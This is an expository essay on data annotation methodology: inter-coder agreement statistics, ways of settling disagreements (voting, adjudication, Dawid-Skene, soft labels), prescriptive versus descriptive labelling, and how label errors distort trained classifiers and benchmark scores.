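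The bar task also differs from coding text because its raters did not know how common each answer was, so they had no reason to favour one. A coder who has read 300 harmless posts in a row may start answering No out of habit, which raises percentage agreement without any skill. Zhao and colleagues recognise that raters' expectations could affect the results and propose a study of them. The bars also had known lengths, whereas text rarely comes with the trusted standard that Krippendorff requires for testing accuracy. Two coders who read an ambiguous post differently may both be following the rules as they understand them, not guessing. If two coders share a misreading, they will agree on a wrong answer, which the method used for the bars would count as luck.

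Zhao and colleagues admit that their task does not represent all coding. But they argue that alpha's supporters present it as a general standard, so one clear failure refutes that claim, and the supporters must show that alpha generally works. This argument is reasonable if alpha is supposed to measure the share of agreement that is not due to chance. It does not make percentage agreement a good substitute for alpha when categories are rare. Zhao and colleagues suggest subtracting about 15 points from the percentage as a crude estimate of reliability, but this would give Anna and Ben 75% in both samples.

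### What to report

Researchers should report both raw agreement and a chance-corrected coefficient with its interval, because no single figure is enough to judge a set of labels. Raw agreement is easy to understand and does not depend on a theory of chance. Alpha is a sensible default for the coefficient because it handles several coders, missing labels and ordered scales. Researchers should say whether the calculation treated the labels as names, ranks or numbers, and should choose the coefficient before seeing the results. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* cites a comparison in which 20 indices gave significantly different results on the same data, so a researcher who chooses afterwards can usually find a flattering one.

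Researchers should also report agreement for each category. One simple measure is the share of labels in a category that the other coder matched. In the lopsided sample, the coders used Yes 12 times between them, and two of those labels matched, so agreement on threats is 17%. For No, 178 of 188 labels matched, or 95%. An overall coefficient can hide such differences when there are many categories, since a category with poor agreement may have little effect on the total.

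The last item is the confusion table, which shows how often two coders chose each combination of categories, and therefore which categories they mix up. In Hayes and Krippendorff's example, no coder called an article a sure loser when another called it a likely winner. This is reassuring, and an alpha of 0.76 alone would not show it. With more than two coders, the table can count pairs of labels. It usually fits in an appendix, and readers who prefer a different coefficient can often calculate it from the table.

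## Resolving disagreement, or keeping it in the data

After Anna and Ben have labelled 100 posts for threats and computed their agreement, ten posts still have conflicting labels. Most training methods expect one label per item, so the researcher needs a way to choose one. The coders can vote, an expert can decide, or the team can discuss each post until everybody agrees. Some researchers reject all three methods for subjective or ambiguous material and would keep every coder's answer, because they regard the disagreement as useful information about the post.

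### Voting, adjudication and discussion

A majority vote relies on the coders being about equally good and making their mistakes independently. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each label 80% of posts correctly. On average, all three will be right on 51.2% of the posts and exactly two on another 38.4%, so the majority will be right on 89.6%. Carla only has to label the posts on which Anna and Ben differ, which saves work.

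A majority vote produces the wrong label when only a minority of coders notice the relevant evidence. If only one coder in five finds the sentence in a paper that mentions coder training, the vote is four to one for the wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues held meetings where that coder would point to the paragraph, and the others would read it and ask to change their labels. Geiger and colleagues think a vote without discussion is fine when agreement is already high, but their coders' agreement was too low in the first round.

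Expert adjudication assumes that one person is right more often than the coders. If Anna and Ben are each right 80% of the time, they will disagree on 32% of the posts. An expert who decides 95% of those correctly brings overall accuracy to 94.4%. The expert never sees the 4% on which Anna and Ben agree and are both wrong, so it's worth including a random sample of agreed posts in the review. The adjudicator's habits also have the most influence on borderline cases, where a model has to learn the category's boundary. If the adjudicator wrote the codebook, the labels may follow rules that aren't written in it.

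Resolving disagreements through discussion assumes that coders will be persuaded by the better argument. It takes the most time, since every coder has to attend to every dispute, but it can correct oversights and reveal gaps in the codebook. The risk is that coders defer to the most confident person instead. Suppose Ben and Carla give way whenever they disagree with Anna, perhaps because she is senior. The team can truthfully report that three coders reached full consensus, but the final labels are Anna's alone. They are right 80% of the time, compared with 89.6% for a silent vote.

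A team can look for this by keeping the first labels and counting how often each coder's label was kept after a dispute. If Anna won 45 of her 50 disputes with Ben, she is either more accurate or more persuasive. An outsider who labels those 50 posts without seeing either label can help tell which. It also helps to discuss disputed posts without saying who gave which label, and to let the senior person speak last. Students who code under a leader with the final say, as they did in Geiger and colleagues' study, may well defer to the leader. But a coder who changes a label after reading a paragraph they had overlooked has a good reason.

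Researchers can also leave out disputed items. *Taming our wild data* (Van Enschot, Spooren and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of intensified language that analysed only the cases on which both coders agreed. The study's author also reported the results from each coder's labels separately, and drew firm conclusions only where all the results supported them. This is a sensible precaution for a study of frequencies, but a training set without disputed items lacks the borderline cases. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) cites evidence that models trained only on high-agreement items can perform worse.

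### Why the agreement figure comes first

If Anna and Ben discuss their ten disputed posts until they agree, alpha becomes 1 in both the balanced and the lopsided sample, so it no longer distinguishes a good codebook from a bad one. Journals therefore want a satisfactory figure from a single round of coding, although van Enschot and colleagues observe that difficult material often needs several rounds.

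The figure from before the discussion is also limited, because it describes the individual coders and not the final labels. If coders are each right 80% of the time, two separate panels of three, each deciding by majority vote, would agree on about 81% of yes-or-no items, compared with 68% for two coders working alone. To measure how reproducible the reconciled labels are, a researcher can have a second team label and reconcile a sample without contact with the first. This is expensive, and the individual figure is still needed to test the codebook.

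Researchers should also keep the original labels in the dataset, since nobody can reconstruct them from the reconciled ones.

### The Dawid and Skene model

A vote gives a careful coder and a careless one the same weight. Better weights would require each coder's error rates, but calculating those seems to require the true labels, which the researcher is trying to find. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate the error rates and the true labels together. They were interested in patient records, where the "true" response is often unavailable.

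The model assumes that each item has one true category, which nobody observes. For each true category, it gives every coder a probability of choosing each label. With yes-or-no labels, two numbers describe each coder. Sensitivity is the probability that the coder says Yes to a real threat, and specificity is the probability that the coder says No to a harmless post. The model also includes the share of threats in the whole set, called the prior.

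Suppose the prior is 0.2. Anna has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.98, while Ben and Carla each have a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.8. Anna says Yes to a post and the other two say No. The model multiplies the prior by the probability of each answer, once on the assumption that the post is a threat and once on the assumption that it isn't:

| | Post is a threat | Post is harmless |
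|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Anna says Yes | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Ben says No | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Carla says No | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.0288 | 0.01024 |

Under the model, the probability that the post is a threat is 0.0288 / (0.0288 + 0.01024), or about 0.74, even though the majority voted No. Anna hardly ever raises a false alarm, so her Yes is 45 times as likely for a threat as for a harmless post. Ben and Carla miss 40% of threats, so a No from either of them is only twice as likely for a harmless post as for a threat.

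The probability depends heavily on Anna's specificity. If her specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.98, the probability would be 0.53, and if it were 0.90, the probability would be 0.36. A small error in one estimate can therefore change the label.

In practice, nobody knows these numbers in advance. The EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm finds them by repeating two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out:

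1. Using the current error rates and prior, calculate the probability of each category for every item, as in the table.
2. Using those probabilities as provisional labels, recalculate the error rates and the prior.

The algorithm can start from each label's share of the votes. In the second step, the post above counts as 0.74 of a caught threat and 0.26 of a false alarm for Anna, and as 0.74 of a missed threat for Ben and Carla. The algorithm repeats the steps until the numbers stop changing. Dawid and Skene call this a "slow but sure" way to find the estimates that best fit the data.

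*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) identifies independence as the key assumption, meaning that once the true category is fixed, one coder's answer gives no information about another's. Coders who trained together may well violate this. If Ben and Carla both learned that vague warnings never count, they will agree with each other on those posts whether or not the codebook supports them. Because the model uses only the labels, it may rate both of them as accurate and Anna as prone to false alarms. It can correct for one coder's carelessness or bias, but if most coders share an error, it will treat that error as correct.

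*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared the model with a majority vote by simulating five expert and seven mediocre coders, with three labels per item. The vote recovered 85.4% of the true labels and the model recovered 88.7%. When the coders' error rates depended on the true category, the vote recovered 79.4% and the model 88.1%. In both cases, a vote weighted by each coder's overall reliability did no better than an ordinary vote, so the gain came from estimating separate error rates for each category. But simulated items always have a true label, and simulated coders don't train together or share a culture, so gains on real data are probably smaller.

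The model also needs enough labels from each coder. With ten categories, it has to estimate 90 separate probabilities per coder, and a crowdworker who labels 20 items doesn't provide enough data for that. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a simple vote beat Dawid and Skene's model when 10 to 20 fairly good coders labelled each item. The model therefore seems most useful when each item has few labels, each coder labels many items, and coders differ greatly.

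*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) describes two later models that change the assumptions about coders and items. MACE assumes that a coder either gives the true label or produces noise, which makes it good at detecting spammers. GLAD adds item difficulty by setting the probability of a correct label at 1 / (1 + exp(−*αβ*)), where *α* is the coder's ability and *β* is how easy the item is. A coder with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when *β* is 1, but only 55% when *β* is 0.1. GLAD can explain why good coders split on a hard item, but it still assumes that one side is wrong.

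### The case that disagreement is information

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, reject that assumption for any task that involves interpreting meaning. They had crowdworkers identify how two medical terms in a sentence were related. When a sentence said that antibiotics are the first treatment for typhus, every worker chose "treats". Another sentence said that when antibiotics were scarce during the Second World War, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. A careful reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't state it, and the workers disagreed. A vote could easily give both sentences the same label. Aroyo and Welty propose giving the clear sentence more weight in training and testing.

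They also argue that detailed guidelines remove disagreement without improving the labels. In their example, guidelines for recording relations between people and places told coders to assume that geographic relations are static. Coders therefore had to record Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington, based on a sentence that said she had left to escape the chaos there.

According to the article, experts are no better than the crowd as judges. Averaged over 12 relations, the crowd's accuracy was 0.81 and the medical experts' was 0.79. The experts tended to mark relations they knew to be true even when the sentence didn't express them, which is a good reason not to let a specialist settle what a text says. But the averages are weak evidence against experts in general, because the crowd's lead comes from one relation, "associated with", on which the crowd scored 0.87 and the experts scored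 0.31. Without it, the experts lead by 0.84 to 0.80. Measuring accuracy also assumes that there are correct answers, which is hard to reconcile with the article's claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative".

A content analyst could accept most of the examples and draw a different conclusion. Aroyo and Welty found that neither experts nor laypeople could tell whether a sentence expressed "cause" or "side effect". A content analyst would find the same problem in a pilot, then merge the two categories or rewrite their definitions. The rule about static relations is a bad rule. Content analysts also treat disagreement as information, but they use it to repair the codebook before the main coding starts, so the dispute is about the disagreement that remains after any reasonable repair.

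Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether such disagreement is more than noise. They showed crowdworkers pairs of sentences and asked them to rate how likely the second was to be true if the first was, using a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable workers and unusable answers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

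If each pair had one true answer and people missed it by varying amounts, the ratings should form a single bell curve. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set ten ratings aside, fitted two models to the rest, one with a single curve and one that could use several, and checked which better predicted the ten. Most pairs had a single cluster of ratings, but 20% had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight. Extra clusters generally helped to predict the held-out ratings, so the disagreement on these pairs was reproducible. The answer for one such pair depended on whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

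Giving people more context did not reduce the disagreement. In a second experiment, workers compared single words, then sentences, then a whole paragraph with a sentence. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 and then 0.56. Fatigue from reading longer texts may explain part of the increase. But fatigue should scatter the ratings rather than split workers into groups, and the split was also stronger for sentences than for single words.

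Pavlick and Kwiatkowski gave annotators little instruction because they wanted to know what people infer without guidance. A codebook could have included a rule on whether swatting is forceful, and much of the disagreement might have disappeared. They accept this, but object that such rules would make the task unnatural. Their result is good evidence that people's readings differ in a stable way, but it does not show that coders with a detailed codebook would differ as much.

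Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for differences between plausible answers, and reserves "error" for mistakes such as slips of attention. She prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that only one side can be right. In one of her examples, somebody asks "Everything ok?" and gets the reply "I'm just mad at my agent", which could reasonably count as a yes or a no. Plank wants researchers to publish each coder's labels and to stop testing models only against a single correct answer. She also recognises that separating error from variation is an unsolved problem, which matters because a dataset that keeps every answer also keeps the careless ones.

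### Soft labels

A soft label records how the coders' answers were split. If 12 of 20 coders call a post a threat, its soft label is 0.6. A majority vote would record Yes, the same label it would give a post that all 20 called a threat. During training, a classifier outputs a probability *p* and receives a penalty that grows as *p* moves away from the label. A common penalty for a soft label of 0.6 is −[0.6 ln *p* + 0.4 ln(1 − *p*)], which is smallest when *p* is 0.6. With the voted label, the penalty is −ln *p*, so training keeps pushing *p* towards 1. A developer who trains a model on soft labels might send posts scored near 0.6 to a human moderator and act automatically only on those near 1.

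A soft label records the share of coders who gave an answer, while Dawid and Skene's model estimates the probability that the answer is true, given how reliable each coder is. For the post that Anna alone called a threat, the soft label is 0.33, because one coder in three said Yes, and the model's probability is 0.74. The model's figure is more useful if there is a true answer, but if the question is how people see the post, the model wrongly discounts the two coders who said No.

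Classifiers trained on single labels do not learn how human opinions are distributed. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski trained BERT, a language model, on the standard single labels and compared its probabilities with human ratings, using only pairs on which the model's top answer matched the majority's. Even on these pairs, the probabilities matched the distribution of human answers poorly. The model sometimes gave one answer a high probability when people disagreed, or divided the probability among several answers when people agreed.

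The main drawback of soft labels is that they need many coders per item. If 60% of people would call a post a threat, a soft label based on five coders has a standard error of 0.22, and one based on 20 still has a standard error of 0.11. Aroyo and Welty found that the distribution of answers in their task stabilized at about 15 workers per sentence. At that rate, 15,000 labels would cover 1,000 sentences, compared with 5,000 at three labels each. Plank hypothesizes that richer labels might make up for having fewer items.

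*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the most direct recent test, a competition called Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi). Teams built systems for four datasets, on sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. One task was to predict the distribution of answers for each item, and the other was to predict each coder's answer.

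By average rank, seven teams beat a baseline that predicted the same common distribution for every item. On the irony data, which consisted of short exchanges in nine languages labeled by 506 coders, the best system's estimate of the share who saw irony was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with about 26 for the baseline. Individual answers were harder to predict. Only four teams ranked above a baseline that always gave the most frequent label. On irony, the winning system got about 28.9% of the individual labels wrong, compared with about 31.6% for the baseline, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline.

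Systems did much better on the paraphrase dataset, where the same four people had labelled everything. Several of the best systems there used these coders' written explanations for their answers, which few datasets contain. The three leading teams overall predicted each coder's answers and then combined them into a soft label. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, did this by showing a large language model examples of each coder's earlier answers. The winning team found that such examples helped a great deal and that details such as the coder's age and gender hardly mattered. Another team, with a smaller model, did benefit from knowing coders' nationality and ethnicity.

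The competition is evidence that part of the disagreement follows patterns, since systems could not have predicted pure noise. It is weaker evidence that developers should train on soft labels. No baseline was trained on reconciled labels, so the results don't show what a developer would lose by taking a vote among coders. Every coder in the test data had also appeared in the training data, whereas a deployed system would have to handle people who had not.

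### One rule, or each person's view

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers should choose between two kinds of labelling before they begin. In prescriptive labelling, all coders apply one written rule, and the researcher treats disagreement as a sign that a coder misapplied the rule or that the rule needs work. In descriptive labelling, coders give their own views, and the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey. A company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher who studies beliefs about hate speech needs descriptive ones. They think most datasets are an undesirable mixture of the two, with labels that neither follow a consistent rule nor record opinions in an interpretable way.

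They illustrated the difference with 60 coders, randomly divided into three groups of 20, who labelled the same 200 tweets:

| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Asked whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
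| Control | The prescriptive question with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group was supposed to apply a criterion, but its members agreed no more than people who gave personal opinions. Ross and colleagues had likewise found that a short definition of hate speech did not make coders more consistent. A researcher who provides a two-sentence definition and then takes a vote has probably collected opinions and treated them as applications of a rule. The kappa of 0.78 shows that hate speech is not too subjective for coders to apply a codebook consistently, though the guidelines may still have defined it poorly.

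The distinction settles the dispute when the purpose of the labels is clear. If a platform has to apply one policy to everybody, soft labels that record coders' private opinions are irrelevant. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) likewise recommends prescriptive guidelines for content moderation. If the aim is to learn who finds which posts hateful, a majority vote discards that information. Suppose one person in ten recognises a phrase as a slur. Those who recognise it will form a majority in less than 1% of random five-coder panels.

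Some problems remain under either approach. The typhus sentence is ambiguous because of its wording, not because the workers had conflicting values that a rule could override or a survey could record. A prescriptive codebook can provide a rule for such sentences, such as an "unclear" category, but a soft label may better record how unclear they are. Disagreement among language models used as coders may also help to find ambiguous sentences.

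A rule can also refer to people's reactions. If the threat code is defined as "a reasonable target would feel in danger", it is prescriptive, but coders have to judge how others would feel in order to apply it. The best evidence for that judgement may be a survey of people who receive such posts. A moderation team could collect descriptive labels from them and then prescribe what share must feel frightened for a post to count as a threat. The same combination might suit preference data, where people choose between a chatbot's answers.

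Descriptive labelling does not solve the problem of careless answers. Röttger and colleagues say that agreement statistics can then at best measure how subjective a task is, because a low figure may reflect real differences or poor work. But the content analyst's test of stability still applies. A person's sincere opinion of a tweet should seldom change within a week, so coders whose answers vary at random will fail a repeat test. Descriptive datasets also need a defined population and enough people from it. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts.

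Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat the choice as partly empirical. Their statistical framework separates sources of variation such as item difficulty, coder bias and situational noise. It allows for either one truth shared by all coders or a separate truth for each coder, and includes a diagnostic for which fits a task better. The framework complements the advice of Röttger and colleagues. A researcher can ask coders to apply one rule, but the control group shows that they may answer a different question. A diagnostic could reveal this before anyone reconciles the labels.

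### Imposed categories

Prescriptive labelling requires somebody to choose the rule. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, studied companies in Argentina and Bulgaria that label images for clients. They found that clients' interests and priorities shaped the labels through instructions that managers passed down to workers, who had little power to question them. On this view, research on coders' personal biases is misdirected, and high agreement may show only that the workers followed instructions.

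The content analyst can reply that a codebook is meant to replace private rules with a common one, and that writing the rule down exposes it to criticism. Röttger and colleagues make this point in favour of prescriptive labelling, arguing that people can read, challenge and disagree with the guidelines. Abolishing the codebook would not give workers control, since the client would still choose the question, the categories and the coders, and decide which answers to pay for.

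This reply depends on how much access people have to the codebook. In 2021, the public learned of 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators because a whistleblower shared them. Even a published codebook doesn't help workers who risk their pay by objecting. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing one belief may disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in the choice. A practical step would be to let coders mark items where they followed the rule but think it gives the wrong answer, and to publish how often they mark one. An agreement statistic can't reveal these objections, because coders who dislike a rule can still apply it consistently.

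### Work that may not need agreement statistics

Another objection comes from qualitative research. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, argue that agreement statistics are not always appropriate. When researchers code interviews to develop themes or a theory, the codes are part of their thinking, and another person with different experience might usefully notice other things, so requiring both to produce the same codes would defeat the purpose. According to Geiger and colleagues, the paper also found that only one in nine qualitative papers in human-computer interaction gave such a statistic.

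In content analysis, Van Enschot and colleagues accept lower agreement between coders in exploratory studies, where researchers can use the agreement statistic to try out definitions and make their intuitions more specific. They expect higher agreement once the categories are fixed and the study tests a claim, and they suggest following exploratory work with a more controlled analysis.

Training labels seldom qualify for the exemption. In an interview study, readers can follow the researcher's interpretation and judge it against the quotations. A classifier receives only the labels and applies the pattern it finds in them to thousands of items that no researcher will read. A developer who doesn't yet know what "harassment" should cover would do well to start by reading posts in the exploratory way, without worrying about kappa. But if the resulting labels will be used to teach a model one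 category, somebody should check that a second person can apply that category.

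## How labelling errors affect trained models and their test scores

Some of the final labels will be wrong, however carefully a team trains its coders and settles their disputes. Developers use labels both to train a model and to score it, so errors can make the model worse, distort its score, or both. The harm depends on how many errors there are and whether they follow a pattern.

### Random slips and learnable mistakes

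Suppose a training set contains 1,000 posts that threaten to break somebody's bones, all in much the same words, and coders accidentally mislabel 20% of them. The model receives 800 Yes labels and 200 No labels for posts that it can't tell apart. Training moves its output towards the share of Yes labels, so it gives such posts a probability of about 0.8. If the developer sets the system to flag every post above 0.5, it will flag all 1,000, including the 200 that the coders got wrong, so it will be more accurate on these posts than the coders were.

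This averaging works only when there are enough similar posts. If the training set had only three posts of this kind, there would be about a 10% chance that at least two of the labels were wrong. Random errors therefore do the most harm when the model classifies unusual kinds of threat. A large model can also memorise individual labelling errors if training goes on too long, and then repeat them on similar new posts.

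Now suppose the coders mislabel just as many posts, but all in one dialect, because they mistake its joking insults for threats. Nearly every joking insult in that dialect has a Yes label, so the model learns to answer Yes for these insults. More labels from the same coders would make it more certain. Hiding the author's background from the model wouldn't help much, since the words reveal the dialect. Amazon's abandoned hiring tool had this problem. According to Geiger and colleagues, the company deliberately left gender out of the data, but the classifier used other features that stood in for it.

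The labelling form can also cause systematic error. In the *Annotation Sensitivity* experiment, changing the form's layout changed the trained models' predictions and performance. Beck, in a dissertation at the University of Munich, likewise concludes that labels depend on who does the coding and how the task is structured. Coders who all use one layout may still agree with each other, so a researcher would have to try a second layout to notice the effect.

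### The arithmetic of a flawed test set

Suppose a model classifies 95% of posts correctly, and a developer tests it on 1,000 posts whose yes-or-no labels are 90% correct. If the model's mistakes have nothing to do with the coders' mistakes, the posts divide like this:

| | Label right | Label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Model wrong | 45 | 5 | 50 |

The model matches the label on the 855 posts where both are right and on the five where both are wrong, since two wrong answers must agree when there are only two categories. Its apparent accuracy is therefore 860 out of 1,000, or 86%. This makes the model look worse than the coders, who were right 90% of the time, although it was right 95% of the time.

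In general, if *a* is the model's true accuracy and *q* is the accuracy of the labels,

score = *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

A perfect model would score *q*, here 90%. Label errors also multiply the expected difference between two models' scores by 2*q* − 1, here 0.8. Models with true accuracies of 95% and 93% would score 86% and 84.4%. The better model still scores higher on average, but the developer needs a larger test set to be sure that it is better.

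A developer who knows *q* can calculate the true accuracy of 95% from a score of 86%. But the result is sensitive to *q*. If the developer thinks the labels are 92% correct, the same score implies a true accuracy of about 93%.

All this assumes that the mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that the 100 wrong labels follow the rule about dialect, and that a model has learned the rule along with everything else the coders did. It scores 100% on the 1,000 test labels but is right about only 900 of the posts. A model that labelled every post correctly would still score 90%. A developer who chooses the model with the higher score will choose the worse one, and adding more test posts labelled by the same coders will not change the result.

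Real test sets usually contain both kinds of error. Random slips tend to lower the score and learned mistakes raise it, so a reader can't tell from the score alone whether it is too high or too low.

When a category is rare, even a low rate of random error can make many of its labels wrong. If 10,000 posts include 200 threats and coders mislabel a random 1% of both the threats and the harmless posts, they miss two threats and label 98 harmless posts as threats. A third of the 296 threat labels are then wrong. A perfect model would flag only the 200 real threats. Scored against these labels, its precision (the share of flagged posts that are labelled as threats) would be 99%, but its recall (the share of posts labelled as threats that it flags) would be only 67%. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean that is the usual summary of the two, would be 0.80, compared with 1.0 if the labels were correct.

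Small test sets have a similar weakness. The online tutorial *Validating Automated Content Analysis* uses a keyword list to find news-related searches on YouTube and compares the results with a person's labels for 30 searches. The list and the person each flagged three searches as news-related, two of them in common, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67. If the person had mislabelled the search that only the list flagged, correcting that label would raise F1 to 0.86, above the 0.8 that the tutorial suggests as a rough standard.

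### Why a kappa of 0.8 guarantees nothing

These calculations need the true labels, which nobody has outside a made-up example. Researchers can avoid this problem by simulating data and setting the true labels themselves. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) did this in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* to test the belief, then common in computational linguistics, that a kappa of 0.8 makes data fit for use.

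Reidsma and Carletta generated 3,000 items, each with one feature and one of five labels. The labels were about equally common, and they varied the strength of the link between feature and label in eight steps. They then used a simulated coder to introduce labelling errors, producing 200 versions of the data with kappas from 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items with the coder's labels and scored it twice on the other 1,000, first against the coder's labels and then against the true ones.

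When the coder made random mistakes, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the coder's. It could filter out these errors even when kappa was very low. A developer with such data would have a better model than the test score suggested.

The result changed when the coder overused the least common label. At low values of kappa, the network's score against the coder's labels was too high, because the network had learned to overuse the same label. In an extreme case, if a label is correct for 17% of items and the coder also gives it to half of the rest, it will appear on about 58% of all items. A model that always answers with this label will seem about 58% accurate, although it is right 17% of the time.

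The kappa below which scores became inflated depended on how strongly the feature was linked to the label. It was about 0.55 when the link was very strong. With strong and moderate links, scores were inflated at kappas that the field considered tolerable, and with a weak link they could be inflated even above 0.8. A model that can learn little about the true labels has low real accuracy, so copying the coder's habit raises its score more easily. No single threshold can therefore separate safe data from unsafe data. The simulation is very simple, but Reidsma and Carletta found the same pattern with larger and smaller datasets and with alpha in place of kappa.

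They also explain why the 0.8 threshold never suited this purpose. Krippendorff's original remark concerned correlations between two hand-coded variables, which tend not to reach statistical significance when reliability is below 0.8. The remark applied only if the disagreement was random, and he advised researchers to check it for patterns.

Coders may overuse a label. In recorded conversations, "Yeah" can mean that somebody agrees or merely that they are listening, and a coder can easily have a habit of choosing one meaning. To find such habits, Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the items on which two coders disagree and testing whether their labels are associated. An association should appear if, for example, one coder tends to label rhetorical questions as yes-or-no questions.

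The test needs an adjustment that they don't mention, because two coders who disagree cannot have chosen the same category, and this alone creates some association between their labels. The test is useless for yes-or-no labels, since every disagreement pairs a Yes with a No. For those labels, it is better to count how often each coder said Yes when the two disagreed. If Anna said Yes in 41 of her 50 disagreements with Ben, at least one of them consistently leans towards one answer.

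A developer should also check which distinctions the model will make. If the classifier merges "agreement" and "listening" into one class, mislabelling one as the other does no harm. For complicated cases, Reidsma and Carletta recommend simulating the kind and amount of error that the developer suspects. This seems more useful than debating small differences in kappa, though it can only cover errors that someone has anticipated.

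### Simulations from communication research

Communication researchers often use a small set of hand-coded texts to check a program that will classify many more. *In Validations We Trust?* (Song, Tolochko and colleagues, 2020) simulated this practice on a large scale. The simulations varied the quality of the human coding and compared the program's apparent performance with its performance against true labels. Poor coding substantially increased the risk that a researcher would reach the wrong conclusion about the program. *Validating Automated Content Analysis* summarises the paper's advice as using more than 1,300 test documents and more than one coder, with a reliability of at least 0.7.

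If a program scores 86% on a sample of 1,300 documents, the margin of error due to chance in which documents were chosen is about two percentage points either way. However large the sample, this margin doesn't account for mistakes that the coders and the program share.

*Establishing standards for human-annotated samples applied in supervised machine learning* (Oschatz, Sältzer and Stier, 2023) directly examines mistakes that coders share. The researchers simulated sets of 1,000 documents, 20% of which contained the concept of interest. Three features of each document influenced its true label, and five simulated coders judged it from the same features. In one version, the coders made random mistakes. In another, each coder gave some features too much or too little weight, but their biases cancelled out. In the third, all the coders were biased in the same direction. The researchers ran each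 version 1,000 times at each of 21 levels of error, for a total of 63,000 simulations.

At any given alpha, F1 measured against the truth was lowest when the coders shared a bias, as expected, because alpha counts their shared mistakes as agreement. More surprisingly, F1 was highest when the coders had different biases that cancelled out, even higher than when they made random slips. Oschatz and colleagues nevertheless conclude that researchers must avoid both individual and shared biases "at all costs". Their results suggest that individual biases are less worrying if several coders with different leanings divide the work, and they do advise finding additional coders to balance a team whose members may share political views.

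They also recommend an alpha of at least 0.8. The evidence for this figure is hard to judge because the F1 scores compared with alpha seem to measure the accuracy of the coders' own labels, not of a model trained on them. If so, labelling errors could affect a model more or less than those scores suggest.

A second set of simulations did include a model. Oschatz and colleagues set aside a tenth of the documents with their true labels, and used 70% of the rest for training and 30% for testing. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and calculated its observed F1 against the coders' labels in the test set and its true F1 against the true labels of the documents set aside.

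The researchers compared three ways of preparing the labels. The observed F1 was slightly too low when one coder labelled each document or the majority decided, and much too high when the researchers kept only documents on which all coders agreed. At an alpha of 0.4 with shared biases, the excess averaged 0.15 to 0.2 and could reach 0.5. The paper contradicts itself about the sign of its error measure, but requiring full agreement clearly led to overestimates. All these errors shrank as alpha rose.

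The likely reason is that discarding disputed documents also removes the hard cases from the test set, so the test documents are easier to classify than those the classifier will handle in use. A developer who leaves disputed documents out of training can still include them in the test set, with the best labels the team can produce.

The thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8 come from different simulations, so the difference between them means little. Trying to reach either can also introduce bias. Researchers commonly adjust the coding until agreement passes an arbitrary threshold, then settle the remaining disputes arbitrarily and ignore them. Grimmer, King and Superti (2015) show in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability* that this can severely bias estimates. For example, a rule that labels every doubtful post No turns random disagreement into systematic error, which is worse for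 a model.

### Errors in published benchmarks

Benchmarks are public test sets that many developers use to compare models. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used ones. An algorithm flagged labels that might be wrong, and crowdworkers checked them. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten test sets. The figure is a minimum because nobody checked most of the labels that the algorithm didn't flag.

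They also compared models on the mislabelled items. Larger models tended to match the wrong labels more often, while smaller ones often did better once the labels were corrected. This is evidence from real data that models learn systematic errors and that doing so raises their test scores.

Label errors matter more as models improve. Suppose 4% of the labels in a yes-or-no test are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes. If the model is wrong on 20% of items, about one in seven of its apparent mistakes is a labelling error. If it is wrong on 1%, the share is about four in five. A score can also be suspiciously high. A model that scores 99% on this test must have matched the wrong label on at least 3% of items, because it learned the coders' mistakes or was trained on the test answers.

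Tests for language models also contain errors. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2025) rechecked a popular multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to medicine, and estimated that about 6.5% of its questions contain an error. Some have a wrong answer in the key, while others are unclear or have more than one correct answer.

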